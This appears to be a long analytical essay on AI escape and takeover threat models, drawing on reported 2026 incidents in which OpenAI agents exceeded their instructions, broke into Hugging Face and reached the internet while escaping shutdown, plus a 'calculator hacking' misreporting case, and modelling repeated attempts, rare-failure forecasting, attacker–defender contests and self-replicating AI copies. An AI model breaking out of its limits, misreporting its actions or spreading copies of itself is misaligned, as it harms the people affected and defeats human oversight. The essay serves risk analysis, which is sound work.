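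OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, work resumed in offline environments on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. Hours before deciding on the wider pause, the company had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents did not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe event the company had seen.

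These events differ widely in severity. Some agents reposted public information where nobody had asked them to, the September model reached the internet, and the July models broke into another company. People could stop all of them, and the incidents led to stronger safeguards. This is good evidence against the claim that partial escapes reveal little, because OpenAI learned which of its controls didn't work while the damage was still small.

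OpenAI tightened both isolation and monitoring after the July break-in, but within weeks of its announcement a model had found a different gap. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) relies on several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that new complexity at each level of ability makes it hard to argue for safety as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

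### Degrees of escape, or no decisive case yet?

This record does not establish that escape comes in degrees or that small escapes will precede any large one. It includes only incidents that people detected and stopped, and if a decisive escape had happened, there might be no one compiling it. It therefore cannot show what share of all escapes people would detect and stop, and a more capable system would probably be harder to catch.

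The incidents are also weak evidence about whether a dangerous AI system would wait until it could win. According to the companies, the models overstepped limits during tests and tasks, not as part of a plan to take power. Suppose someone gives 50% probability to the view that any dangerous AI system will make clumsy attempts first, and 50% to the view that the most dangerous kind will wait. She would have expected incidents like those of 2026 with 95% probability on the first view and 90% on the second, since clumsy models can exist alongside patient ones or come before them. After learning of the incidents, she should raise her probability for the first view only to about 51%.

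The September incident gives a more specific reason for caution. For two and a half hours after the alert, neither the network restrictions nor the automatic shutdown was restraining the model. The damage was small largely because the model was working on a search task. A system with the same access and a plan for using it could have done more in that time. It is unclear whether such a system could also have copied itself and kept running elsewhere, since that requires more than an internet connection.

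Better evidence would come from comparing how a model behaves when an escape looks likely to fail and when it looks likely to succeed. If it misbehaved about equally often either way, there would be less reason to fear a patient system. If it misbehaved only when success looked likely, its good record elsewhere would be much less reassuring. Monitors could look for signs in a model's written reasoning that it is calculating its chances, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's goals. A model that recognised the experiment as a test would also have the same reason to behave well as one that expected to fail.

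## Do many cheap attempts make the outcome gradual?

When a plan works only if every step succeeds, trying it many times does not make the threshold for a first success less sharp. It makes the first success come earlier, and over a narrower range of proportional improvement. Hackers can attack many networks with the same program, and people send chatbots billions of messages a day, which gives even a very rare failure many chances to occur. The number of successes can still grow gradually if each does limited harm, and so can the record of failures if people notice them.

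### One success in a thousand tries

For a plan of n steps that must all go right, the chance that a single try succeeds is P = exp(−n × loss), as for the 50-token answer, with the loss now measured per step. A try fails with chance 1 − P. If the tries are independent, all N of them fail with chance (1 − P)^N, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − exp(−n × loss))^N

For a plan of 50 steps, the formula gives:

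| Loss per step | Success in one try | At least one success in 1,000 tries | Expected successes in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.005% | 4% | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.06% | 42% | 0.6 |
| 0.12 | 0.25% | 92% | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 8% | almost 100% | 82 |
| 0.01 | 61% | almost 100% | 607 |

With one try, a 50% chance of success requires a loss of about 0.014. With 1,000 tries, a loss of about 0.145 is enough, which is roughly ten times as high. At that loss, a single try succeeds 0.07% of the time, so a tester who ran the plan 100 times would most likely see only failures.

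With more tries, the rise also takes less progress. To go from a 10% to a 90% chance with one try, the loss has to fall 22-fold, from 0.046 to 0.0021. With 1,000 tries, it has to fall only 1.5-fold, from 0.183 to 0.121. If the loss fell with model size as fast as it did on GPT-3's addition problems, the first drop would take a model 27 times larger, while the second would take a model only 1.6 times larger, an increase that could easily come in a single new release.

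When P is small, the chance of at least one success in N tries is close to 1 − exp(−N × P). Raising that chance from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold increase in P, however many tries there are. P depends exponentially on the loss, so when the loss is high, a small proportional fall in it multiplies P by 22. With a million tries, the loss needed for a 50% chance rises to 0.28, and the range of loss over which the chance goes from 10% to 90% narrows to 1.2-fold.

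The rise is steeper with 1,000 tries than with one only when loss is measured on a logarithmic scale. In absolute terms, the rise covers a slightly wider range of loss with 1,000 tries (0.062) than with one (0.044), so it would take longer if the loss fell by a fixed amount each month. Scaling laws, however, describe proportional falls in loss.

### Counting successes

The average number of successes, shown in the last column of the table, keeps rising long after at least one success has become almost certain. At a loss of 0.12, 1,000 tries produce two or three successes on average, and at 0.01 they produce about 600. If each success means one stolen email account, the total harm keeps growing as the loss falls, and people who notice the first few thefts can respond before there are hundreds.

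OpenAI has tracked a harmless failure of this kind called "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 did it about 35 times per 100,000 replies. Because no single case matters much, the company can measure the rate, try to lower it and compare it between releases. Nobody could do this for an event that ends human control the first time it happens.

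### Why ten thousand tries can still fail

Real tries don't follow the simple formula, because some targets are much harder than others. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent tries at each of a range of mathematics and programming problems. Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. The formula, which assumes that all the problems are equally hard, predicts 86%. Models from the Pythia family solved none of these problems even with 10,000 tries. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one try and 56% with 250, where each try was a session of reading and editing code.

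Brown and colleagues found that the average success rate often followed a power law in the number of tries:

−ln(average success) ≈ a / N^b

where a and b are positive constants for each model and set of tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is odd, since the chance of failing every try at any one problem should fall exponentially, which is much faster. They checked 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, and each one did follow an exponential curve. The average falls more slowly because a few problems with tiny success rates stay unsolved for a very long time.

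If, for example, the success rates of different problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after N tries is 1/(N + 1), a power law with b = 1. After 1,000 tries 0.1% remain, whereas if every problem had a success rate of 50%, practically none would remain after 20. More generally, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law only if there are enough very hard problems, and their proportion determines b. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had broken the pattern, supports their explanation. Attackers could get it to comply with every harmful request within the permitted number of tries, so none of the requests was very hard, and its average rose faster than a power law.

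Varying difficulty therefore does make the average more gradual. For a single target with a low success rate, reaching a 90% chance of success takes about 22 times as many tries as reaching 10%. For a set of targets that follows a power law with b = 0.5, the same rise in the average takes about 480 times as many. But the average matters only to someone who cares about the total across many targets. A criminal who will settle for any company needs only the easiest one, and will succeed sooner than the average suggests. A saboteur who wants one particular power station faces that target's steep curve, or has no chance if the model lacks a necessary skill.

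The same pattern appears in newer AI agents. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, gave two agents three separate tries at each of 80 problems. The agents succeeded in 70% of later tries at problems they had solved the first time, but only 6% at problems they had failed. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, cites a coding agent that solved 33.2% of tasks with one try and 49.5% with five fresh ones, whereas five independent tries would give 86.7%. Yang also argues that retrying in the same conversation works badly because the model's earlier mistakes mislead it. This is plausible, but in his main example three consecutive tries raised success only from 76.1% to 81.2%, which could equally be due to a few very hard tasks.

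*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough way to adjust for tries that tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between any two tries is ρ, then N tries count as about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.1, a thousand tries count as about ten, and in the 50-step example a 50% chance of at least one success would need a loss of 0.054 instead of 0.145. The rule can mislead when the correlation comes from varying difficulty. In *Unsatz* the correlation was nearly 0.7, so by this rule any number of tries would count as fewer than 1.5 independent ones, yet the models that Brown and colleagues tested kept solving new problems after thousands of tries.

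An attacker needs only one success, while a defence has to work every time, and models can rank differently on these two standards. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight tries at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model succeeded at least once on 19 tasks but did not pass all eight tries on any of them. Claude Opus succeeded at least once on 17 tasks and passed all eight tries on six. If the tasks had been break-ins, Gemini would have been the more dangerous model, but Opus would be the better choice for a bank that needs consistent results.

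A success is also useful only to someone who can recognise it. Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems with 100 tries at each, and to 98.4% with 10,000. With the same increase in tries, the methods Brown and colleagues used to pick out the right answer improved by less than one percentage point, to about 41%. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but somebody with 10,000 different recipes for a pathogen would have to test them in a laboratory, which is expensive.

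### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

If a model fails dangerously once in 100 million messages, a test of a million messages will probably miss it, while ten billion real messages will produce about a hundred cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from tests in which none had occurred. A reply either contains dangerous instructions or doesn't, but the probability that a given prompt produces them is continuous. The researchers measured this probability for each test prompt and looked at how the highest probabilities grew as they added prompts.

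In a simple version of their method, the riskiest of 100 prompts might have a 10^−6 chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest of 1,000 a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a 0.2% chance and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1.7% chance. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values, on a scale where this pattern forms a straight line.

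Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They also had some success predicting how often unusual instructions would lead a model to pick power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. However, in most of the tests on dangerous substances, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, not of any harmful answer. They also assumed that later prompts would resemble the test prompts, so the forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt.

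That assumption matters in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. The method is likely to fail when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

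They then trained a model to make the forecasts more accurate, which reduced the squared error about 60-fold in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. But a model that fails predictably can still be dangerous. An earlier version of the training, without safeguards, also improved the forecasts, but partly by making the model worse, raising its highest chance of revealing the password from about 11% to over 50%.

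Asking a model the same question many times can reveal other failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most probable tokens. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. They could also estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common and then correcting for how much more likely each answer had become. But innocent rewording could raise the probability of a harmful answer, in one case from about one in a million to 19%, so testing a single wording is a poor way to measure the risk from a request.

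*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a mildly bad reply, one in ten of those produces a worse one, and so on for four stages, the final probability is 1 in 10,000, though no stage involves anything rarer than one in ten. The method needed as few as 200 tests, but only for endless or repetitive replies, and with artificial prompts. It also depends on a score that rises as a failure gets closer, so it would give no warning of a failure that depends on one missing skill.

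OpenAI tests its forecasts against what happens after release. Williams and colleagues replayed earlier ChatGPT conversations with a new model and estimated how often it would misbehave in 20 different ways. Most estimates were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which GPT-5.4 did 21 times as often as predicted, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real system closely enough. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

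Most of the evidence so far concerns misbehaviour in single replies rather than in long plans. It shows that developers can sometimes forecast a rare failure before seeing it, if they have chosen the right failure to measure and the right kind of prompt.

### Will people see a failure before a success?

Failures give warning only if people notice one before the first success. If a try succeeds with chance P, and people notice a failed try with chance v, the chance that a success comes before any noticed failure is

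P / (P + v × (1 − P))

When each try has a 0.1% chance of success and people notice one failure in a hundred, the first success comes without warning 9% of the time. If the chance of success rises to 10% and monitoring stays the same, that figure rises to 92%. Even if people noticed half of all failures at this higher success rate, it would be 18%. Warnings therefore become less likely as models improve, unless monitoring improves too. An AI system that waited until it was likely to win would avoid the long run of failures.

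A warning also has to lead to better defences. At a constant 0.1% chance per try, 1,000 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success. If defenders learned enough from each failure to make the next try 1% less likely to succeed, that total chance would stay below 10%, however many tries followed. But if attackers learned enough to make each next try 1% more likely to succeed, the total chance would reach 50% after about 210 tries, compared with 693 at a constant 0.1%. Which side learns faster probably depends on who can see why a try failed. Defenders may also learn about only one route at a time, as OpenAI's repeated incidents in 2026 suggest.

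Developers can monitor the risk before a failure occurs. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability of a dangerous reply among the prompts a model receives after release, and using its growth to estimate how much longer the model can safely stay in use. This could work for dangerous instructions, where the probability is measurable, but it is much harder for an escape because nobody knows which sequence of actions to measure.

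When the first success is irreversible, the evidence has to come beforehand, and gathering it from clean test results is very slow. To keep the risk of any success in 1,000 tries below 1 in 100,000, the chance per try has to be below 1 in 100 million. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300 million independent tests without a success. Limiting the number of tries is easier. When the chance per try is small and constant, allowing ten tries instead of 1,000 cuts the risk about a hundredfold, even if nobody knows the chance. Cash machines limit tries this way by keeping a card after a few wrong PINs.

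## When does a small lead over human defenders decide the contest?

Unlike a PIN, which stays the same while a thief guesses at it, a security team that notices an intruder fights back, so the intruder's chance of success depends on the strength of both sides. Economists describe such struggles with a contest success function, a formula that uses both sides' strength or effort to calculate each side's chance of winning. In some contests, a side that is 10% stronger wins barely more than half the time, and in others it almost always wins. If AI against human defenders is a contest of the second kind, AI could go from usually losing to usually winning with less than a 10% increase in strength.

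### What a 10% lead is worth

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard formula in 1980. He was studying rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win favours such as a monopoly from the government. If one side has strength x and the other has strength y, the first side wins with

chance = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The decisiveness parameter m determines how much a lead matters. If the two sides have strengths x and y, the first side's odds of winning are (x/y)^m, so a 10% lead gives odds of 1.1^m to 1. At m = 0, each side has an even chance whatever their strengths. As m grows without limit, the stronger side's probability of winning approaches 1.

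| m | Chance of winning with a 10% lead | Strength needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 51.7% | 23 times the opponent's |
| 1 | 52.4% | 9 times |
| 3.4 | 58% | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 72% | 1.25 times |
| 50 | 99% | 1.04 times |

Suppose an AI attacker's strength doubles every four months while the defenders' stays the same. The attacker's chance of winning takes about 25 months to rise from 10% to 90% if m is 1, 2.5 months if m is 10, and 15 days if m is 50. Someone who tracked only the attacker's strength would see the same smooth curve in all three cases.

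Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the formula can describe either the probability of winning the whole prize or each side's share of it. Two companies competing for customers might split the market 52 to 48, in which case a small lead has a small effect. But if the prize is control of a network, one side gets all of it.

Hirshleifer also proposed an alternative in which the difference between the two strengths matters, not their ratio:

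chance = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k takes the place of m. With k = 0.04, a side with 110 units against 100 wins 60% of the time, and a side with 1,100 against 1,000 wins 98% of the time. The ratio form gives the same chance in both cases. If the difference form is right, a steady 10% lead becomes more decisive as both sides grow.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited open battlefields where both sides have full information. He preferred the difference form where the weaker side can hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired, because that form gives even a side that puts up no fight some chance. Computer networks, where intruders can hide for months, seem closer to the second case. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both formulas from basic assumptions. The ratio form assumes that doubling both sides' strength leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged,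 and the difference form assumes the same about adding an equal amount to both. Neither assumption is obviously true of AI and its human opponents.

### Where steepness comes from

A contest can be steep because luck plays little part in it. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes a model in which each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. The less the random factors vary, the higher m is and the less often the weaker side wins.

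Luck also averages out over many engagements. A side with a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent engagements wins the majority about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 engagements it does so 99.9% of the time. If m is 1 in each engagement, a side with a 10% lead wins each one about 52% of the time but wins the majority of 101 about 68% of the time, as it would in a single contest with an m of about 8. A small lead can therefore affect the overall result much more than it affects any single engagement. For small leads, quadrupling the number of engagements roughly doubles the effective m.

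The averaging works only if the engagements are independent. If 101 companies run the same software and a single flaw opens all their networks, the 101 engagements amount to one, and the chance stays near 55%. The result also depends on how many engagements a side has to win. An attacker that needs only one success in 101 can win even if it is far weaker than the defenders, while one that needs all 101 has to be far stronger.

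Fighting can also enlarge a lead. During the First World War the engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for battles in which every soldier can shoot at any enemy. If the armies have x and y soldiers, who put enemies out of action at rates a and b,

dx/dt = −b·y and dy/dt = −a·x

The quantity a·x² − b·y² stays constant throughout the battle, so an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If 110 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones until one side is wiped out, the larger army wins with about 46 left. In hand-to-hand combat, where each soldier fights one opponent at a time, Lanchester's linear law applies and only 10 would be left. The square law magnifies a small lead because the side that is ahead loses soldiers more slowly. Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's laws as the limit in which m is infinite, since the equations include no randomness.

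The square law probably fits hacking poorly, because hackers don't usually put defenders out of action. The nearest equivalent to that might be a flood of false alarms that leaves a security team less time for each real one. If the law did apply to AI, numbers would matter more than skill. AI agents a quarter as effective as human experts would need only twice the numbers to match them, and a developer can copy an agent cheaply.

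### What is m for AI against people?

No one has measured m for AI against human defenders. Even for human conflicts, Jia and Skaperdas found very little research that estimates contest success functions from data.

Battles are the best available comparison. Hwang (2009), in *Contest Success Functions*, estimated m at 0.7 from 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.4 from 188 battles in the Second World War. By these estimates, an army twice as strong as its opponent would have won 62% of the time in the earlier wars and 91% of the time in the later one. A 10% lead would have made little difference in either.

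The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier data are counts of soldiers, while the later data are ratios of "combat power", which also accounts for weapons and effectiveness. Some of the apparent increase in m may come from this better measure of strength. Commanders also send reinforcements or withdraw depending on how a battle is going, which can bias any estimate.

Strength in battle has many components. Jia and Skaperdas summarise work by Rotte and Schmidt on battles since 1600, in which superior leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points and superior intelligence by 26. Increasing the ratio of attackers to defenders by one, such as from 2:1 to 3:1, added only about 5 points. The historians who rated leadership knew who had won, which may have inflated its effect. Still, an AI system with a huge lead in speed and numbers could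 lose because it planned badly, and one without that lead could win because it planned well.

The value of m also depends on the units. Measuring an army by the square of its number of soldiers, instead of the number itself, halves m for the same battles. A model's 10% higher score on a capability index therefore can't be entered into the formula as a 10% advantage in fighting strength.

One possible way around this is to use Elo ratings, which rank chess players. They use the difference form, scaled so that a player 100 points ahead should score 64% and one 400 points ahead 91%. A researcher could find m for a resource by measuring how many Elo points a player gains when the resource is doubled. A gain of about 120 points corresponds to m = 1, and 1,200 points to m = 10.

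Researchers could do the same for hacking by matching AI attackers against human security teams of equal strength, so that each side won half the time, and then doubling the attackers' computing budget. If the attackers' success rate rose to 67%, m would be 1, and if it rose to 97%, m would be 5. The evidence from 2026 doesn't come from a test like this. The jump from no successes to complete success on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range looks like the result of a steep contest, but no security staff were defending that network, and nobody knows how much stronger the later models were on a scale that would give a value of m.

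### What happens when both sides grow stronger?

AI could give attackers and defenders more capacity at the same time. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found that in some kinds of conflict, equal growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

One of their models concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D of them at random. The attacker is left with an average of

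zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

where neither A nor D can exceed N. For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days left to the attacker | Zero-days if the attacker finds 10% more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

In a system with 100 flaws, a 10% lead matters much less than how thoroughly both sides have searched. If each side has found 10, the defender has missed most of the ones the attacker found. Once the defender has found all 100, the attacker has nothing left to use, however large its lead.

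The average number of zero-days falls smoothly from 25 to 0, but for an attacker who needs only one, the chance of having it barely changes until the defender has fixed almost every flaw. If both sides find 99 of the 100 flaws, the defender has missed one, and there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found it. Fixing that last flaw reduces the chance to zero.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern in a model of invasions. A thinly spread army leaves gaps where the attacker can concentrate its forces, but with enough troops on both sides, the defender can hold the whole border. They suggest France would probably have done better in 1940 if both countries had had twice the resources, because cost was one reason the Maginot Line of fortifications stopped short of the Belgian border.

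Defenders don't always benefit when both sides scale up. If each missile fired at a ship meets one interceptor that works 80% of the time, on average two out of ten missiles get through, and 20 out of 100. More missiles and interceptors then mean more hits, unless the defender can launch many interceptors at each missile. Tricking employees into revealing passwords may be more like this case than like searching for software flaws, because there is no finite list of tricks to fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe left such attacks to later research.

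The zero-day model also leaves out new flaws added during the search. In practice, developers keep changing their programs, so defenders have to find flaws faster than developers introduce them. Real defenders also need time to write a fix and get people to install it. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Mozilla fixed the Firefox flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, but Claude Mythos Preview could still take over fully updated programs, so defenders had not yet found every flaw that the newest model could use. These cases don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. To find out, researchers would need to count the flaws each side found in the same software and measure how long the fixes took to reach users.

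### Can gradual progress produce a decisive lead?

Even without a jump in ability, one side might get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in 2019 and corrected himself in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, a term Carlsmith also uses. Here it means the ability to take over the world. A "soft takeoff" is progress like that of the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

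He thinks that since the Industrial Revolution, a country with a 30-year technological lead over its rivals could probably have conquered them. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and one that kept its discoveries secret might stay ahead for several years.

Under a contest success function, faster progress shortens the lead a side needs to decide the contest, even when strength grows smoothly. If strength grows by 10% a year, a one-month lead makes one side only 0.8% stronger, and with m = 10 that side wins 52% of the time. If strength grows tenfold a year, the same lead makes it 21% stronger, and it wins 87% of the time.

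Kokotajlo later concluded that he had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. A company with 100 secret ideas is two years ahead of rivals that produce 50 a year. If AI makes everyone's research ten times faster, the rivals need only ten weeks to catch up. He compares two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the leader's progress comes from ideas available to everyone, the gap in time shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

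He concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to gain it. He also doubted the company would have to win a war. It might gain control of a government through lobbying and activism, perhaps after its own AI systems had taken control of the company.

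The correction is less reassuring when the opponents are people working without AI. A company's lead over its competitors shrinks because they speed up too, but unaided human defenders wouldn't, so an AI system that improved quickly would pull further ahead of them every month. A commenter on the review added that spies and leaks might not become much faster even if research did, which would keep secrets safe for longer. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would be enough.

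### Defenders who respond

The most direct reply is that defenders will have AI too. How much it helps them depends on whether it adds to each side's strength or multiplies it. Suppose an attacker has a strength of 110 and a defender 100, and both get an AI system that adds 900. The attacker's lead shrinks from 10% to 1%, and even with m = 50 its chance of winning falls from 99% to 62%. But if AI multiplies each side's strength by ten, the lead is still 10% and the chance is still 99%. The defenders must also be able to trust their AI not to join the attacker, as AI systems do in the takeovers that Carlsmith describes.

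Defenders often have an advantage of position too, which Jia and Skaperdas model by giving the two sides different weights in the formula. Suppose the defender would have three-to-one odds against an equally strong attacker. An attacker with a 10% lead then wins 46% of the time with m = 10, down from 72% with equal weights, but still wins 98% of the time with m = 50. A good position can therefore offset a small lead only if the contest isn't too steep.

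Most real contests also have more than one round, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe's models have only one. They expected that further rounds would not usually change the pattern they found, but had not explored this in depth. Whether extra rounds help the weaker side depends on how a loss affects its chances in the next round. In Lanchester's battles, each loss makes the next one more likely. But a company that has survived a break-in can fix the flaw and may end up better protected. An attacker with a 10% lead and m = 10 that must win three rounds in a row has a 38% chance of doing so if nothing changes between rounds, and a 25% chance if the defender halves the remaining gap after each loss.

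But defenders need time to adapt. In September 2026, OpenAI's model ran for two and a half hours after the alert. An AI system that could complete all three rounds in that time would in effect be fighting only one, because the defenders would have little chance to adapt between rounds.

Uncertainty about each side's strength also makes forecasts less sensitive to a small lead. Suppose m is 50 and a forecaster estimates that an AI system is 10% stronger than its opponents, with a typical error of about 20%. She should give it a 68% chance of winning, not the 99% she would give if she were certain of the 10% lead. Her forecast will rise gradually as the estimated lead grows, even though the actual contest is close to all-or-nothing.

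The same uncertainty means that the danger begins at a lower strength than the formula alone suggests. If she knew for certain that the AI system had only 80% of its opponents' strength, its chance of winning would be about one in 70,000. If 80% is instead an estimate with a typical error of 20%, she should put the chance at about 14%.

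## At what point could AI copies sustain themselves?

An AI system could escape human control without winning a decisive contest if it copied itself to new computers faster than people shut the copies down. The population can keep growing if each copy starts, on average, more than one other before it is shut down, and dies out if the average is below one. This is the clearest candidate for a real threshold under smooth progress, because a slight improvement in a model's skill at copying itself could push that average above one, whatever metric testers use.

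### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, for the average number of people each infected person infects. For AI, R is the average number of new running copies each copy starts before someone shuts it down. If both happen at steady rates per running copy,

R = rate of starting new copies / rate of shutdown

Suppose each copy starts a new one every ten days on average. If copies last nine days on average, R is 0.9, and if they last eleven, R is 1.1.

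When R is below 1, one copy leads on average to 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) copies in total, counting itself. At R = 0.9 that makes 10, and the line always dies out in the end. When R is above 1, the average total has no limit, but a particular line may still die out by chance while it is small. A simple branching process assumes that the number of copies each copy starts follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent chance events. The chance s that one copy's line survives indefinitely is then the solution of

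s = 1 − exp(−R × s)

| R | Average total from one copy | Chance that one copy's line survives | Chance that at least one of 20 lines survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | no limit | 2% | 33% |
| 1.1 | no limit | 18% | 98% |
| 1.5 | no limit | 58% | almost 100% |

The last column assumes 20 independent starting copies. At R = 1.1, each line has an 82% chance of dying out, so the chance that all 20 die out is 0.82^20, or about 2%.

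The survival chances would be lower if some copies spread much more than others. For example, if people shut copies down at random at a constant rate, a few copies last far longer than the rest, and one line's chance of surviving at R = 1.1 falls from 18% to 9%. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which studies harmful instructions passing between AI agents, found very uneven spread, with 43% of the agents infected in the first 30 time steps infecting nobody else and the top 20% causing 62% of the further infections.

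One failed outbreak is weak evidence of safety, because most lines die out even when R is slightly above 1. Someone who thinks R is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1 and then sees a single copy's line die out should lower her probability for 1.1 only from 50% to 45%.

Suppose each copy can try to take over ten machines before it is shut down. R is then ten times the success rate per try, so it passes 1 when the success rate passes 10%. A test of 100 tries has a typical error of about 3 percentage points, so it could not reliably distinguish 9% from 11%. But we know where this threshold is, unlike most danger thresholds. Someone who measured R at 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.9 in successive models would have a clear warning.

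### Yudkowsky's nuclear pile

Yudkowsky has compared AI to a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains that the comparison is about self-improvement. Making an AI more intelligent might do little until its intelligence reaches a critical level, after which each improvement leads to further improvements.

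The comparison with a nuclear pile arguably fits copying better than self-improvement. The pile's multiplication factor corresponds to R, and its number of neutrons corresponds to the number of copies. Adding neutrons doesn't change the factor, whereas a self-improving AI system would keep changing its own factor, which would complicate the mathematics.

The first pile to sustain a reaction, built in Chicago in 1942, also shows that people can cross such a threshold safely. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Enrico Fermi raised the factor to 1.0006. Radioactivity doubled every two minutes, and he shut the pile down after 28 minutes, when radioactivity had increased 16,000-fold. At that factor, doubling takes about 1,150 generations of neutrons. Raising the factor by another 0.65% would have taken the pile to prompt criticality, where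 the reaction no longer depends on the small share of neutrons that emerge late and so grows much too fast to control. Fermi knew where both thresholds were, but nobody has comparable knowledge of AI copies.

### How sharp would the threshold be?

Just above R = 1, growth takes many generations. At R = 1.1, 20 copies become a million in about 114 generations, compared with 16 at R = 2. If a generation takes a week, this growth takes just over two years at R = 1.1 and less than four months at R = 2. If a generation takes an hour, even the slower case takes less than five days, so an R slightly above 1 gives people time only if copying is slow.

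R also falls when suitable machines run short. If it starts at 1.1 and copies choose their targets at random, it drops to 1 once they occupy about 9% of the suitable machines, and growth stops. Defenders can also lower R, from 1.1 to 0.99, by securing 10% of the vulnerable machines at the start. If R is 2, they have to secure more than half to bring it below 1. Even after R falls below 1, existing copies may take a long time to disappear. At R = 0.9 and a week per generation, a million copies would take about two and a half years to dwindle to one.

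A given model also has no single value of R, because machines differ in how easily a copy can get in and how long it lasts there. When the AI Security Institute discovered in July 2026 that agents had acted outside a test, it contained them within about an hour. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from the research group Palisade, cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy on a neglected household device might last for months. The population can survive as long as R is above 1 in at least one environment, and copies can keep spreading from there to places where R is lower.

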